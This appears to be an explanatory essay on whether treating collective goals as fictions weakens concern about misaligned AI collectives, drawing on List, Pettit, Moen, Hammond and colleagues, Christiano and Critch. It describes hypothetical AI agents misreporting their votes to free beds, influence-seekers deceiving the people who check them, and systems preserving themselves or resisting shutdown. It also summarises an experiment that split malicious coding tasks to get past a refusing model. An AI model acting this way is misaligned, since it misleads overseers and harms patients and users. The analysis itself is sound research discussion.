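# Does treating collective goals as fictions weaken concerns about misaligned AI collectives?

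## What is meant by a misaligned AI collective and by a fictional goal

A misaligned AI collective is a group of AI systems that reliably brings about results its designers or users do not want. People often say that such a group wants something or is trying to do something. Fictionalism about collective goals is the view that such statements are useful as-if talk and that no group literally has a goal. If that view is correct, AI collectives may seem to deserve less worry, because something without goals cannot have harmful ones. Whether this follows depends largely on what "goal" and "misaligned" mean, and writers on the subject use both words in more than one way.

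Suppose a hospital runs several dozen AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own using other software. Some fetch patient records, some assign beds, and some draft discharge letters. After a few months, the ward managers notice that patients who recover slowly keep going home too early, and one manager says, "The swarm wants empty beds." Nobody told any agent to empty beds. The sentence is still useful, because a manager who believes it can guess what will happen to the next patient who recovers slowly. But it is hard to say what would make it true. It might describe a goal that the group has, serve as shorthand for what particular agents are doing, or be a figure of speech, like talk of what the bond market wants.

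The hospital is imaginary, but people often talk about groups of AIs this way. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* (2026), defines a swarm as a group of AIs that work together toward a shared goal, and gives hospital administration as one harmless use. In the same article, David Krueger, a safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, compares a swarm to a bee colony, which he thinks might be better seen "as having one single mind". According to The Indian Express, in *Why Hugging Face hack should make you worry more about AI*, the AI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 had begun to call themselves a "collective".

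### Goals, agents and behaviour that tends to a result

The definition of an agent that most of this debate works with comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, states it as three minimum conditions:

- The system has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
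- It can act on its environment, on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals.

Someone who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all three conditions. On this definition, a goal is a state of the system, not just a pattern that an observer finds in its behaviour. The hospital agents would have the goal of empty beds only if something in the group tracked how full the ward is, something marked a fuller ward as worse, and both steered what the agents do. These states need not be inside a single member (one of the AI systems that make up the group). List holds that hardware as different as brains, computers and the procedures of an organisation can realise agency. A shared log that every hospital agent reads and updates might be enough to represent the ward.

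Many groups do things together without meeting the conditions for being an agent. List's examples are workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They produce a joint effect and may even share intentions, but he considers only the individuals to be agents. The pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment are even further from being an agent, because treating them as one explains nothing.

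Outward behaviour alone can mislead us about whether a group is acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Shared Agency* retells a case from John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance performance, and only then are they acting together. Searle attributes the difference to their intentions, though not every theorist agrees that the difference must be internal. An engineer who watches fifty AI agents converge on the same server may likewise be unable to tell from their behaviour alone whether they are acting together.

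A weaker notion than "goal" is therefore useful. Outcome-directed behaviour keeps tending to one result and adjusts when circumstances change, whatever the system represents internally, if anything. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, described it when he told CBS News that a swarm "changes approach when a door turns out to be locked". Searle's picnickers also behave this way. If the shelter is locked, they will head for the trees, and the group will still end up more or less dry, although it has no aim and nobody in it needs to be thinking about anyone else. So a group can show outcome-directed behaviour without having a goal in List and Pettit's sense.

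### Fictionalism, realism and interpretivism

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, defends fictionalism in its current form. He accepts that it can be useful to treat a group as an agent, and holds that the real agents are all at the individual level. The usefulness comes in three varieties, which Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, set out in order to reject them:

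- An expressive fiction is a figure of speech. "The swarm wants empty beds" is then a compact way of describing what many agents are doing.
- A pragmatic fiction is a way of speaking about those who represent the group. Moen's clearest case is a dictatorship, where "the state has decided" means that the dictator has. If one scheduling agent gave orders to all the others in the hospital, talk of what the swarm wants could be talk about the scheduler.
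- A theoretical fiction is a model for predicting what the group does. Scholars of international relations write that country A "desires" to cut its defence budget and "believes" that country B will do the same, usually without taking either country to be an agent.

Philosophers disagree about which views count as fictionalism. Tollefsen (2025), in *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, uses the word only for the view that ascriptions of mental states to groups are always false. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. Moen treats such an ascription as an expressive fiction. Tollefsen classes Quinton's view among those on which ascriptions to groups can be true, because they can be true of the members. Moen's broader usage is convenient for the question about AI, since the group has no goal beyond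 those of its members whether the ascriptions are always false or can be true of the members.

Realism about group agents is the view that some groups literally have beliefs and goals that do not reduce to those of their members. Its best-known defenders, List and Pettit, use firms, courts and states as their main examples.

Interpretivism is a less demanding view, on which a system has goals if ascribing them reliably explains and predicts its behaviour. The view comes from Daniel Dennett, who called the strategy of treating a thing as a rational agent the "intentional stance" and counted anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" by that strategy as an intentional system. A volcano doesn't qualify, because physics predicts it better. List explains that for an interpretivist, being an agent consists in being successfully interpreted as one, while for a realist like him, successful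 interpretation is only good evidence that the three conditions hold.

Suppose the ward manager's sentence predicts discharges very well, better than any account of the individual agents. An interpretivist, a realist and a fictionalist will all expect the same patients to go home early, but they will disagree about whether the sentence is true. The interpretivist will say that the swarm does want empty beds. The realist will say that it probably does, and will want to know which states in the system function as the goal. The fictionalist will keep using the sentence for planning but deny that it is literally true of the swarm.

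### Misalignment in one system and in many

In AI safety, alignment usually concerns a single system. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define it as the problem of getting one AI system to act in the way its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, would value and prefer. They note that some writers also require what the system does to be good or beneficial. Definitions of misalignment vary too, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies the term to unintended behaviour that arises because of problems with a system's objectives. Leonard Dung calls a model misaligned when its goals, its values and the function it optimises do not correspond to what its designers want.

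All of these definitions mention goals or objectives, even Carlsmith's, which makes them awkward to apply to groups. If no group has a goal, then no group has an undesirable one, and no group's behaviour can stem from a fault in its objectives. A fictionalist who adopted one of these definitions unchanged could conclude from its wording alone that no group is ever misaligned, whatever it does to the patients.

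Collective-level misalignment is better defined by results than by goals. A group of AI systems is misaligned if it reliably brings about results its designers or users do not want, even if each member, taken alone, behaves acceptably. The word "reliably" excludes one-off accidents. Because this definition leaves out goals, it covers delivery robots that jam the same corridor every morning as well as robots that conspire, and some readers will find "misalignment" too strong a word for the first case.

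People who worry about AI collectives mostly start from the difference between aligning individual members and aligning the group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that conformity can drive populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states, and concludes that individual alignment does not guarantee collective safety. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written for general readers, Bariach and Law (2026) likewise argue that building well-behaved AI one model at a time is not enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) agrees, but cautions that none of the studies it cites establishes that the members were perfectly aligned before they began to interact. Some of the group's problems may therefore have already been present in its members.

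A bolder version of the concern is about agency. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), a key challenge is that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals distinct from those of any individual in the group. This is the version that fictionalism seems to threaten, because it attributes a real goal to the group, while fictionalists say that talk of such a goal can only be a manner of speaking.

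### What Hammond and colleagues claim about emergent agency

The report by Hammond and 43 co-authors gives the fullest statement of the concern and names three ways in which a group of AI systems can fail. Miscoordination is failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective. Conflict is failure to cooperate among agents with different objectives, and covers any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as between sellers in a market. These definitions are based on the members' objectives and the designers' intentions, and none of them refers to a goal of the group as a whole.

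Hammond and colleagues discuss such a goal later, under emergent agency, one of seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. The other six are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, and multi-agent security. Emergent agency is the possibility that innocuous systems, when combined, produce qualitatively different goals or capabilities. Their example is termites. A single termite may be incapable of building a mound, yet a colony builds one proficiently, so the capability is emergent. It might also be unreasonable to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, although attributing that goal to the colony could predict its behaviour very well.

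For AI, they treat capabilities and goals separately. A program that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals could together design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could design alone. Their example of an emergent goal is a group of moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot is only meant to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but the group might subtly and systematically shift users' political views. They suggest that more advanced groups could come to seek power, preserve themselves or compete against other groups, because such aims can be useful to a collective even when they are useful to none of its members.

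Hammond and colleagues take what they call a Dennetian perspective, ascribing goals only when doing so is useful for prediction. They describe the possible result as a "(seemingly) goal-directed collective". They do not claim, as a realist would, that such a collective has irreducible motivational states. Their position is close to interpretivism, and someone who regards group goals as theoretical fictions could accept nearly all of it.

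They are also tentative about whether any of this happens. They call discussion of emergence among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative", because such phenomena are hard to identify in theory and in practice. In a footnote, they note that this is their only section on risk without a case study. They mention a swarm of simple, termite-inspired robots that build large structures without central coordination, but say they know of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, nor of any that poses an obvious risk. The closest example in the report is an experiment by Jones and colleagues, who split malicious coding tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that does not. The pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, while each model alone did so in less than 3%. An overview table lists this under emergent agency, but the text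 presents it as only an accumulation of abilities. That seems the better description, because the harmful goal belonged to the human who divided up the work. In *New Report* (2025), its announcement of the publication, the Cooperative AI Foundation also conceded that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Both documents date from February 2025, about seventeen months before the Hugging Face attack.

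### Unintended harm and persistent pursuit

Two different worries run together in this literature, and evidence for one may be no evidence for the other.

In one kind of misaligned collective, interaction between the members causes harm that none of them intended. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, acting as drivers. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Although both drivers were trying to let the ambulance through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The same report describes GovSim, a benchmark in which Piatti and colleagues had language models share a fishery, a pasture and a limited capacity for pollution.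 Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Philosophers know the pattern from environmental damage, which can be severe even though each polluter is only pursuing their own project and no one person has enough effect to intend the whole.

The other worry is that a group persistently pursues a harmful result and works around attempts to correct it, finding another route when someone closes one off. Nothing in the driving experiment suggests this. The blockage there was a by-product of badly matched habits, and giving both drivers the same convention removes its main cause.

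The moderation bots' political drift could be a side effect or an outcome the group pursues, and a description of the harm will not show which. To find out, the operator could run a perturbation test, changing the conditions or the members and checking whether the group still reaches the same result. If the operator alters one bot's rule for ranking posts and the drift stops, the drift was a side effect. If the other bots then change what they do and the drift resumes, the group shows outcome-directed behaviour, and the operator has a harder problem. In the hospital case, a record of early discharges is enough to establish unintended harm, but a claim of persistent pursuit needs a record of what happened after the managers tried to stop them. Even that record would not show where the persistence comes from, because each discharge agent might be persisting independently, as each picnicker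 does in trying to get out of the rain.

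## The philosophical case for and against treating group goals as fictions

If the hospital's agents keep discharging patients early after the managers step in, they may do so because of something in each agent or because of how the group combines their actions. A similar distinction divides fictionalists and realists about group goals. Much of their dispute is about whether one can always trace what a group seems to believe or want back to its members.

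Two of the three kinds of fiction that Pettit rejects have a long history. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin held the expressive version, treating groups as agents only "for the sake of brevity of discussion". The pragmatic version goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought a group can speak only through its representative. If that representative is an assembly, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of everyone. On this view, a parliament wants lower taxes when most of its members vote for them.

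As Moen notes, Pettit accepts that talk of what the bond market or the electorate wants is metaphorical. He objects when fictionalists say the same of groups with an organised way of forming judgments and acting on them, such as courts and committees. His argument starts from a flaw in Hobbes's account, which overlooks that a majority's judgments can be inconsistent with each other.

### The discursive dilemma

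Three members of a group have to judge three connected statements: p, "if p then q", and q. In a hospital, p might be "this patient's fever has gone" and q might be "this patient can go home". In Moen's version, A accepts all three statements. B accepts p but rejects "if p then q", perhaps because the patient lives alone, and so rejects q. C accepts "if p then q" but thinks the patient still has a fever, and so rejects q too.

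| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| C | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority view is not. A group that adopted it would hold that the fever has gone, that the patient can go home if the fever has gone, and that the patient cannot go home. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. No procedure guarantees both that a group follows its members on every statement and that it is consistent.

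The trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that, on connected statements like these, no procedure can satisfy four conditions together. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets them out:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of individual judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are complete and consistent as well.
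- Anonymity: every member's judgments have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on what the members think of that statement, and depends on it in the same way for every statement.

So a group has to give something up. It could require a larger majority. With k statements, a threshold above (k − 1)/k rules out inconsistency. For three statements that means more than two thirds, so A, B and C, who split two to one on each, would have no collective view on any of them. Majority voting also works if the members can be ordered from left to right so that the supporters of any statement are all on one side, because the majority then agrees with the member in the middle. List and Pettit see no good reason to expect this pattern, even among experts who have discussed the matter. They also don't want to give some members more weight, which they consider undemocratic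 and wasteful of what the others know. They prefer to drop systematicity, so that the group's judgment on one statement can depend on its judgments on others.

One way to do this is a premise-based procedure, in which the members vote on p and on "if p then q", and the group accepts whatever follows. Here it accepts q, and the patient goes home. Another is a conclusion-based procedure, in which the members vote directly on q. Here they reject it, and the patient stays in. The group must then also reject at least one premise, and it needs a further rule to decide which. The three members hold the same opinions in both cases, so whether the patient goes home depends on the procedure.

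A group can even adopt a judgment that every member rejects. In one of Pettit's cases, a conclusion holds if and only if three conditions are all met. Suppose three people must decide whether to discharge a patient, who should go home if and only if she has recovered, someone can look after her, and her medicines are ready. Each member doubts a different condition, so each thinks she should stay. But each condition has two votes out of three, so the group will discharge her if it votes on the conditions separately.

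List and Pettit conclude that the members' attitudes cannot explain what such a group believes, because two groups whose members think exactly alike may reach different judgments. In their account, a group with a fixed procedure takes in its members' judgments, checks them against each other and corrects conflicts, much as a person does who wants consistent beliefs. They say this shows a "surprising degree of autonomy". They describe groups that settle conflicts by discussion in a similar way, with the members acting as parts of one mind reconsidering its views.

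The mathematics is undisputed and refutes Hobbes's simple majoritarianism, but it shows only that the procedure affects the result. Moen distinguishes between a group having consistent attitudes and a group controlling how it forms them. Any mechanical rule that always returns a consistent answer achieves consistency, but realism requires that the group have this control.

### Moen's reply: the members are in control

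Moen's 2023 argument begins with a principle of parsimony from Dennett, that we should ascribe no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit, on the other side of the debate, accept this principle too. If the members' beliefs and desires explain what a group does, there is no reason to add a group mind. Moen considers group discussion an easy case, because all the reasoning happens in the participants' heads. Fixed procedures are harder to explain this way, and he makes two points about them.

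One possibility is that somebody, say B, sets the agenda. If B puts only q to the vote, the group rejects it, and we can explain this by B's wanting q rejected. If B puts all three statements to the vote under the premise-based procedure, the group accepts them all, and we can say that B cared most about getting p accepted. Moen concludes that the outcome, "whichever way it goes", is the agenda setter's construction. He adds that even an agenda setter who picks a procedure on principle has a crucial effect on the result.

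This is the weaker of his two points. Without independent evidence of what B wanted, an explanation that fits either outcome explains very little. Affecting a result is also different from controlling it. For example, a hospital director who chose premise-based voting years ago because she thought it fair did not decide that this patient should go home today.

Moen's other point is that ordinary members can vote strategically, misreporting what they believe to get a result they prefer. Suppose B and C care more about q than about the reasons for it, and know that the group will use the premise-based procedure. If they voted honestly, they would help get q accepted, which they both oppose. So B also votes against p, and C also votes against "if p then q".

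| | p | If p then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| B | Rejects, but believes it | Rejects | Rejects |
| C | Rejects | Rejects, but believes it | Rejects |
| Majority | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The group now rejects q, as B and C wished, and the procedure has no conflict to correct.

This version of the example has a problem, because logicians usually count "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false. On that reading, nobody can consistently reject both p and "if p then q". B could avoid the inconsistency by copying C's honest ballot, which would make the majority agree with C on all three statements. But if C copies B's honest ballot at the same time, the two only swap votes, and the group still accepts q. Strategic members therefore need to know something about each other's plans.

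The example in Moen's 2021 paper avoids this problem. A committee of three must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, and all agree that she should get it if, and only if, she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. A thinks she is both. B thinks she is a good researcher but a poor teacher, and C thinks the opposite. If they all vote honestly, majorities find her good at research and good at teaching, but a majority opposes tenure. If B and C care most about the tenure decision, then under the premise-based procedure B will deny that she is a good researcher and C will deny that she is a good teacher. Both ballots are consistent, and she does not get tenure.

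Under the conclusion-based procedure, B and C can vote honestly against tenure. But each might care more about one of the reasons than about tenure. If B mainly wants the committee to recognise the candidate's research, and C her teaching, they will vote honestly under the premise-based procedure and she will get tenure. Under the conclusion-based procedure, they will vote for tenure even though they privately oppose it, since the committee can only grant it by endorsing both her research and her teaching.

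| | B and C care most about a reason | B and C care most about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based procedure | Tenure | No tenure |
| Conclusion-based procedure | Tenure | No tenure |

The two rows are the same, and Moen finds the same pattern under a third procedure, which selects the consistent set of judgments closest to the members' ballots. List and Pettit's case for group autonomy depended on different procedures giving different results. If members vote strategically, the result depends on what they want, and the procedure is only part of the environment in which they pursue it. Group agency then plays no part in the explanation, and Moen concludes that it is at most a useful fiction. He is willing to keep using it in all three of the ways that Pettit lists.

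How widely this applies depends on how common strategic voting is. Moen appeals to a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s and that Dietrich and List later extended to judgments on connected statements. Roughly, under this theorem, a procedure with three or more possible outcomes is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. But "open to manipulation" means only that in some possible case a member could change the outcome by misreporting. Whether members will do so depends on what they want and know, and in the tenure example Moen assumes that each knows how many votes there are on each side.

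Moen also concedes that if members preferred to report their honest view of every statement, whatever the result, the procedure would decide what the group believes. The group would then control its own attitudes, as the realists say, and understanding it would require treating it as an agent. But he doesn't expect people to behave like this. List and Pettit had suggested that a culture of honesty might lead them to, if members approve of sincere voting and value one another's approval. Moen answers that members would have to know each other's true opinions and disapprove of lies in practice, and that they are unlikely to disapprove when the lies give most of them what they want. His fictionalism therefore depends on a claim about human motives, and motives can differ from group to group.

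### Whether successful interpretation is enough

Pettit has another answer for people who regard group agency as a theoretical fiction. According to Moen, Pettit relies on Dennett's interpretivism to argue that if a committee reliably behaves as we would expect from the beliefs and goals we ascribe to it, there is nothing fictional about ascribing them.

Dennett's favourite illustration is a chess computer, and Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, describes three ways to predict its moves. From the physical stance, we would study its components and the laws that govern them, which would take far too long. From the design stance, we would expect it to work as its makers intended. From the intentional stance, we assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, and we work out what a good player would do. Dennett remarks that anyone who finds this too fanciful can refuse to do it, but will lose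 to the computer. Realists about groups argue similarly that someone who insists on looking only at a firm's members will miss patterns that are obvious to its competitors.

Moen replies that interpretation does not settle the matter if a simpler account is available. Even if modelling a group as an agent predicts its behaviour well, parsimony favours explaining that behaviour through the members if they control what the group does. List and Pettit compare explaining a group through its members to explaining a person through her neurons. If we look only at the details of her brain, we miss a pattern in her behaviour that would remain even if those details were different. Moen thinks the analogy fails because people are strategic agents and neurons are not. Neurons have no preferences about what the person ends up believing, and they do not change how they fire to bring about a preferred result.

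In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues that people do not have strategic parts. He imagines Linda, who does not want to consume less and so denies that greenhouse gases warm the planet. In his view, there are no agents inside her that believe the science and suppress it. Economists have modelled self-control as a contest between a farsighted planner and several short-sighted "doers", but Moen holds that the resulting strategies are still the person's own.

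Moen also argues that strategic members make a group harder to interpret. In an example from the 2021 paper, a political party votes on whether greenhouse gases cause warming, whether cutting them would spare the economy, whether it would leave individual liberty tolerably intact, and whether the party should therefore support cuts. All three members believe that the gases cause warming, but two of them oppose the cuts and, unsure how the others will vote, vote against every premise. The party ends up denying something that all its members believe and that the evidence plainly supports. An observer can understand this denial by looking at the members, but not by treating the party as a rational agent with access to that evidence. He infers that group agency has limits even as a fiction.

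An interpretivist can reply to both arguments. Prediction can succeed at two levels, and it is not obvious why success in predicting the members should cancel success in predicting the group. Moen says he does not object to the idea that higher-level and lower-level explanations can complement each other. An observer could also say that the party dislikes climate policy and so denies the facts that would support it. Most of us would explain Linda the same way, and we can use this explanation to predict the party's next statement on the subject fairly well. Moen is right that it leaves out how the denial came about. The two sides still disagree about what a goal is. The interpretivist thinks a reliable pattern is enough, while Moen also requires that the pattern have no adequate lower-level explanation.

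A weaker fictionalism and deflationism both avoid some of this dispute. Moen claims that group behaviour can be explained through the members, but a fictionalist need not claim this. Some legal theorists say that judges read a statute as if one coherent author had intended it, though the legislators had conflicting aims. These theorists can deny that the author exists without translating each claim about its intentions into claims about individual legislators. So if a reduction to members fails, that does not by itself refute fictionalism. Deflationists, by contrast, accept that a group has a goal if it meets the everyday criteria for having one. They don't take this to show that the goal has causal powers of its own or that explanations need it. A deflationist could agree with the ward manager that the swarm wants empty beds, and still expect to learn most of what matters by examining the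 agents.

### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Moen's argument is about groups of people, and the application to AI below is an inference he does not draw. The argument requires that members care what the group ends up doing, have some idea of how the others will act, and can change their own contribution accordingly.

Simple swarm robots, unlike committee members, do not act strategically. A termite-inspired building robot may place a brick wherever it senses a certain arrangement of bricks, and turn aside when another robot is in the way, but it has no preference about the finished wall and cannot misreport what it senses to get a different one. It is therefore more like a neuron than a committee member, and Moen's reason for treating committees differently from brains does not apply to it. This does not show that the swarm is an agent, since it might lack anything that represents the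 wall or marks one result as better than another, and so fail List and Pettit's conditions. A fictionalist about robot swarms would have to argue on such grounds, because the robots do not strategically control what the swarm does.

Language-model agents are harder to classify. Suppose three of them decide on discharges by voting on each of the three conditions from the earlier example: whether the patient has recovered, whether someone can look after her, and whether her medicines are ready. Each agent reads different records and honestly reports what it finds. The panel may then discharge a patient even though every agent, if asked, would have kept her in the hospital. None of the agents steered the result. The engineer who wrote the voting rule set the agenda, but unlike B in Moen's example, she need not have wanted or foreseen this outcome.

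Moen concedes that a group of consistently honest members would control its attitudes and count as an agent. Developers mostly want their models to report honestly, and if they succeed, they would remove his main obstacle to real group agency. But Moen may be conceding too much. List's definition requires a goal, and a panel that only votes on whether to discharge patients makes a judgment about each one but has no obvious goal.

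One agent could instead be given the task of freeing beds, and it and a like-minded agent could see how the third is voting. If the two start to report that patients have recovered when the records suggest otherwise, Moen's analysis fits almost unchanged. "The swarm wants empty beds" is then shorthand for what those two agents are doing, and the goal lies in the members, though that may not reassure anyone. Many systems will contain both kinds of member, such as a fixed script that assigns beds and a few language-model agents that negotiate over them. In those systems, the argument covers only part of the group.

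Copies of a single model with the same instructions and the same records will tend to judge alike, so the discursive dilemma will rarely arise among them. The group's beliefs are then just the beliefs of each copy. But copies that have read different records can disagree as A, B and C do.

Moen treats individual members as real agents and denies that kind of agency to the group, so people who doubt that language models have beliefs or goals at all cannot apply his argument to groups of these models. If the members' goals are also fictions, we cannot trace the group's behaviour to real agents within it, and strategic voting cannot be what separates a mere group from a true agent.

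Moen's tenure table could be used to check a particular system. The hospital could select cases where the agents' separately recorded judgments conflict and run them through the panel twice, once with votes on the conditions and once with a direct vote on discharge. Honest agents would discharge some patients under the first procedure but not under the second. If the decisions are the same under both procedures, the agents are probably adjusting their votes to get the result they favour.

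## Whether the absence of real collective goals implies the absence of collective misalignment

Suppose the hospital runs this check and finds that two of its agents adjust their votes to free beds. The fictionalist was right about the panel, but patients who recover slowly are still going home too early. A ward manager may wonder whether the result gives her any reason to worry less.

### The reassuring argument

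Someone who thinks it does could argue as follows:

1. A group is misaligned only if it has goals that conflict with ours.
2. No group has goals.
3. So no group is misaligned.
4. So concern about misaligned AI groups is misplaced.

Moen does not draw this conclusion, but a reader of his work might. The word "goal" has two meanings in this debate, and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if "goal" has the same meaning in both.

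If a goal is a mental state, as it is for List and Pettit, then fictionalists accept step 2. Step 1 is false if we define collective-level misalignment by results. A defender can make step 1 true by defining misalignment in terms of goals, but then step 4 no longer follows. The manager was worried about patients, and the argument shows only that "misaligned" is the wrong word for what is happening to them.

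Now suppose that a goal is just outcome-directed behaviour. Step 1 becomes more plausible, at least for the worry about persistent pursuit, since a group whose behaviour tends toward no particular result is not pursuing one. But fictionalism no longer supports step 2. A fictionalist can agree that early discharges resume after each intervention by the managers. Anyone who treats the swarm's goal as a theoretical fiction has largely accepted this already, because the model would be useless if the group's behaviour had no such pattern.

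| | "Goal" means a mental state | "Goal" means outcome-directed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | True only if misalignment is defined by goals | Plausible for persistent pursuit, false for unintended harm |
| Step 2 | What fictionalists hold | Fictionalism gives no reason to believe it |
| Step 3 | True at most as a matter of wording | Unsupported |
| Step 4 | Does not follow | Unsupported |

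The argument is persuasive only if its meaning changes between steps 2 and 4. The reader has to accept step 2 because groups have no minds, then take step 4 to mean that groups cannot keep producing the same harm.

### Collective harm without a group mind

Bank runs are a familiar case of collective harm that needs no group mind. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound to begin with. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the example to show how a shared belief can make itself true. The depositors would all have preferred the bank to survive. Several well-known accounts of AI risk describe much larger harms that also do not require a group mind.

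*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the word "alignment" to economies and states as well as to AI systems, using it to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. It argues that today's economy is fairly well aligned because it depends on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. We can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because we earn enough to pay them. If AI systems do most of the work, most of the money will stop going to workers, and firms will have less reason to make what people want. States may change in a similar way. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens than governments that need to tax them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might also be less responsive.

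Kulveit and colleagues say that society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its own specification, so this scenario does not require a plot. They sometimes write as if institutions had goals, for instance when they warn of "self-serving" states that optimise for their own persistence and power. A fictionalist can describe the same danger without attributing goals to the state, by saying that the officials and programs that keep the state running get more resources while those that put citizens first get fewer.

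*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong, one of which arises because machine learning is better at achieving what we can measure than what we care about. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security might at first prevent crime, but later find it easier to suppress complaints and hide its failures. People would notice some of these problems and improve the measures. Eventually, though, their attempts at reform would have to contend with millions of systems, each pursuing some simple target, and society would resist correction even though it had no collective goal of doing so.

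Christiano's other scenario is about systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, since good performance gets it deployed, so training may select for these systems by accident. He thinks the problem is the same whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents". Selection explains much of this scenario without collective goals, though it seems to involve them more than the previous scenario does, and he writes of patterns that "want" to expand. Patterns that expand their influence become more common than patterns that don't. Selection does not explain his prediction that influence-seekers will learn to deceive the people checking on them. That requires something to model those people, though the individual members could do this.

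Andrew Critch's account bears most directly on fictionalism. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he introduces the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to play out the same way no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such as producer and consumer account for these processes better than facts about particular agents do.

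Critch's main story is about a "production web" of automated companies. Companies adopt AI tools that manage their staff, and those without the tools fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until nobody outside can follow what they are doing, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. In other versions of the story, software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition keeps favouring whoever produces fastest. Critch calls this a control loop, and he declines to treat the process as an agent because he thinks that would confuse more than it would help. So he describes outcome-directed behaviour in a group without claiming that the group has a goal, a combination missing from the reassuring argument.

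These scenarios are hypothetical, and not all of them start with well-behaved members. Christiano describes what might happen if we fail to align individual systems with our intentions. The companies in Critch's story have "true objectives" hidden in opaque networks that earlier training tuned for productivity, so a critic could call it a story about many individually misaligned AIs. Of the three accounts, only *Gradual Disempowerment* says explicitly that things could go wrong while every AI system meets its specification. Even there, the specifications might be ones nobody would have chosen on reflection.

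Jedlička raises a different objection to the gradual scenario: its feedback loops all make matters worse. He expects people to protest, organise and fight over AI long before they lose their influence, and thinks this makes a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt the forecast, but it does not support the reassuring argument. On his view, people's resistance would prevent the harm, and that resistance would be needed whether or not the economy has a mind.

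*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disrupting that ability is enough. If the hospital's managers can no longer make sure that patients stay until they are well, they have lost control of discharges, even if nothing else in the hospital has a plan for discharges.

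### What instrumental convergence requires

Fictionalism could still matter because one of the main arguments for fearing advanced AI also assumes that a system has goals, and it may fail for groups that have none. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued for the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain things are useful for almost any goal, so many different agents will probably pursue them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives Bostrom's list as self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal, since the change would probably mean fewer paperclips.

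The argument is alarming because it can be used to predict the behavior of systems whose goals nobody knows. If the swarm literally wants empty beds, the managers should expect it to hold on to its access to the booking system and to obstruct anyone who tries to switch it off, even if it has never done either. If the swarm wants things only in a manner of speaking, the argument no longer supports that prediction. Hammond and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they suggested that advanced groups might come to seek power or preserve themselves.

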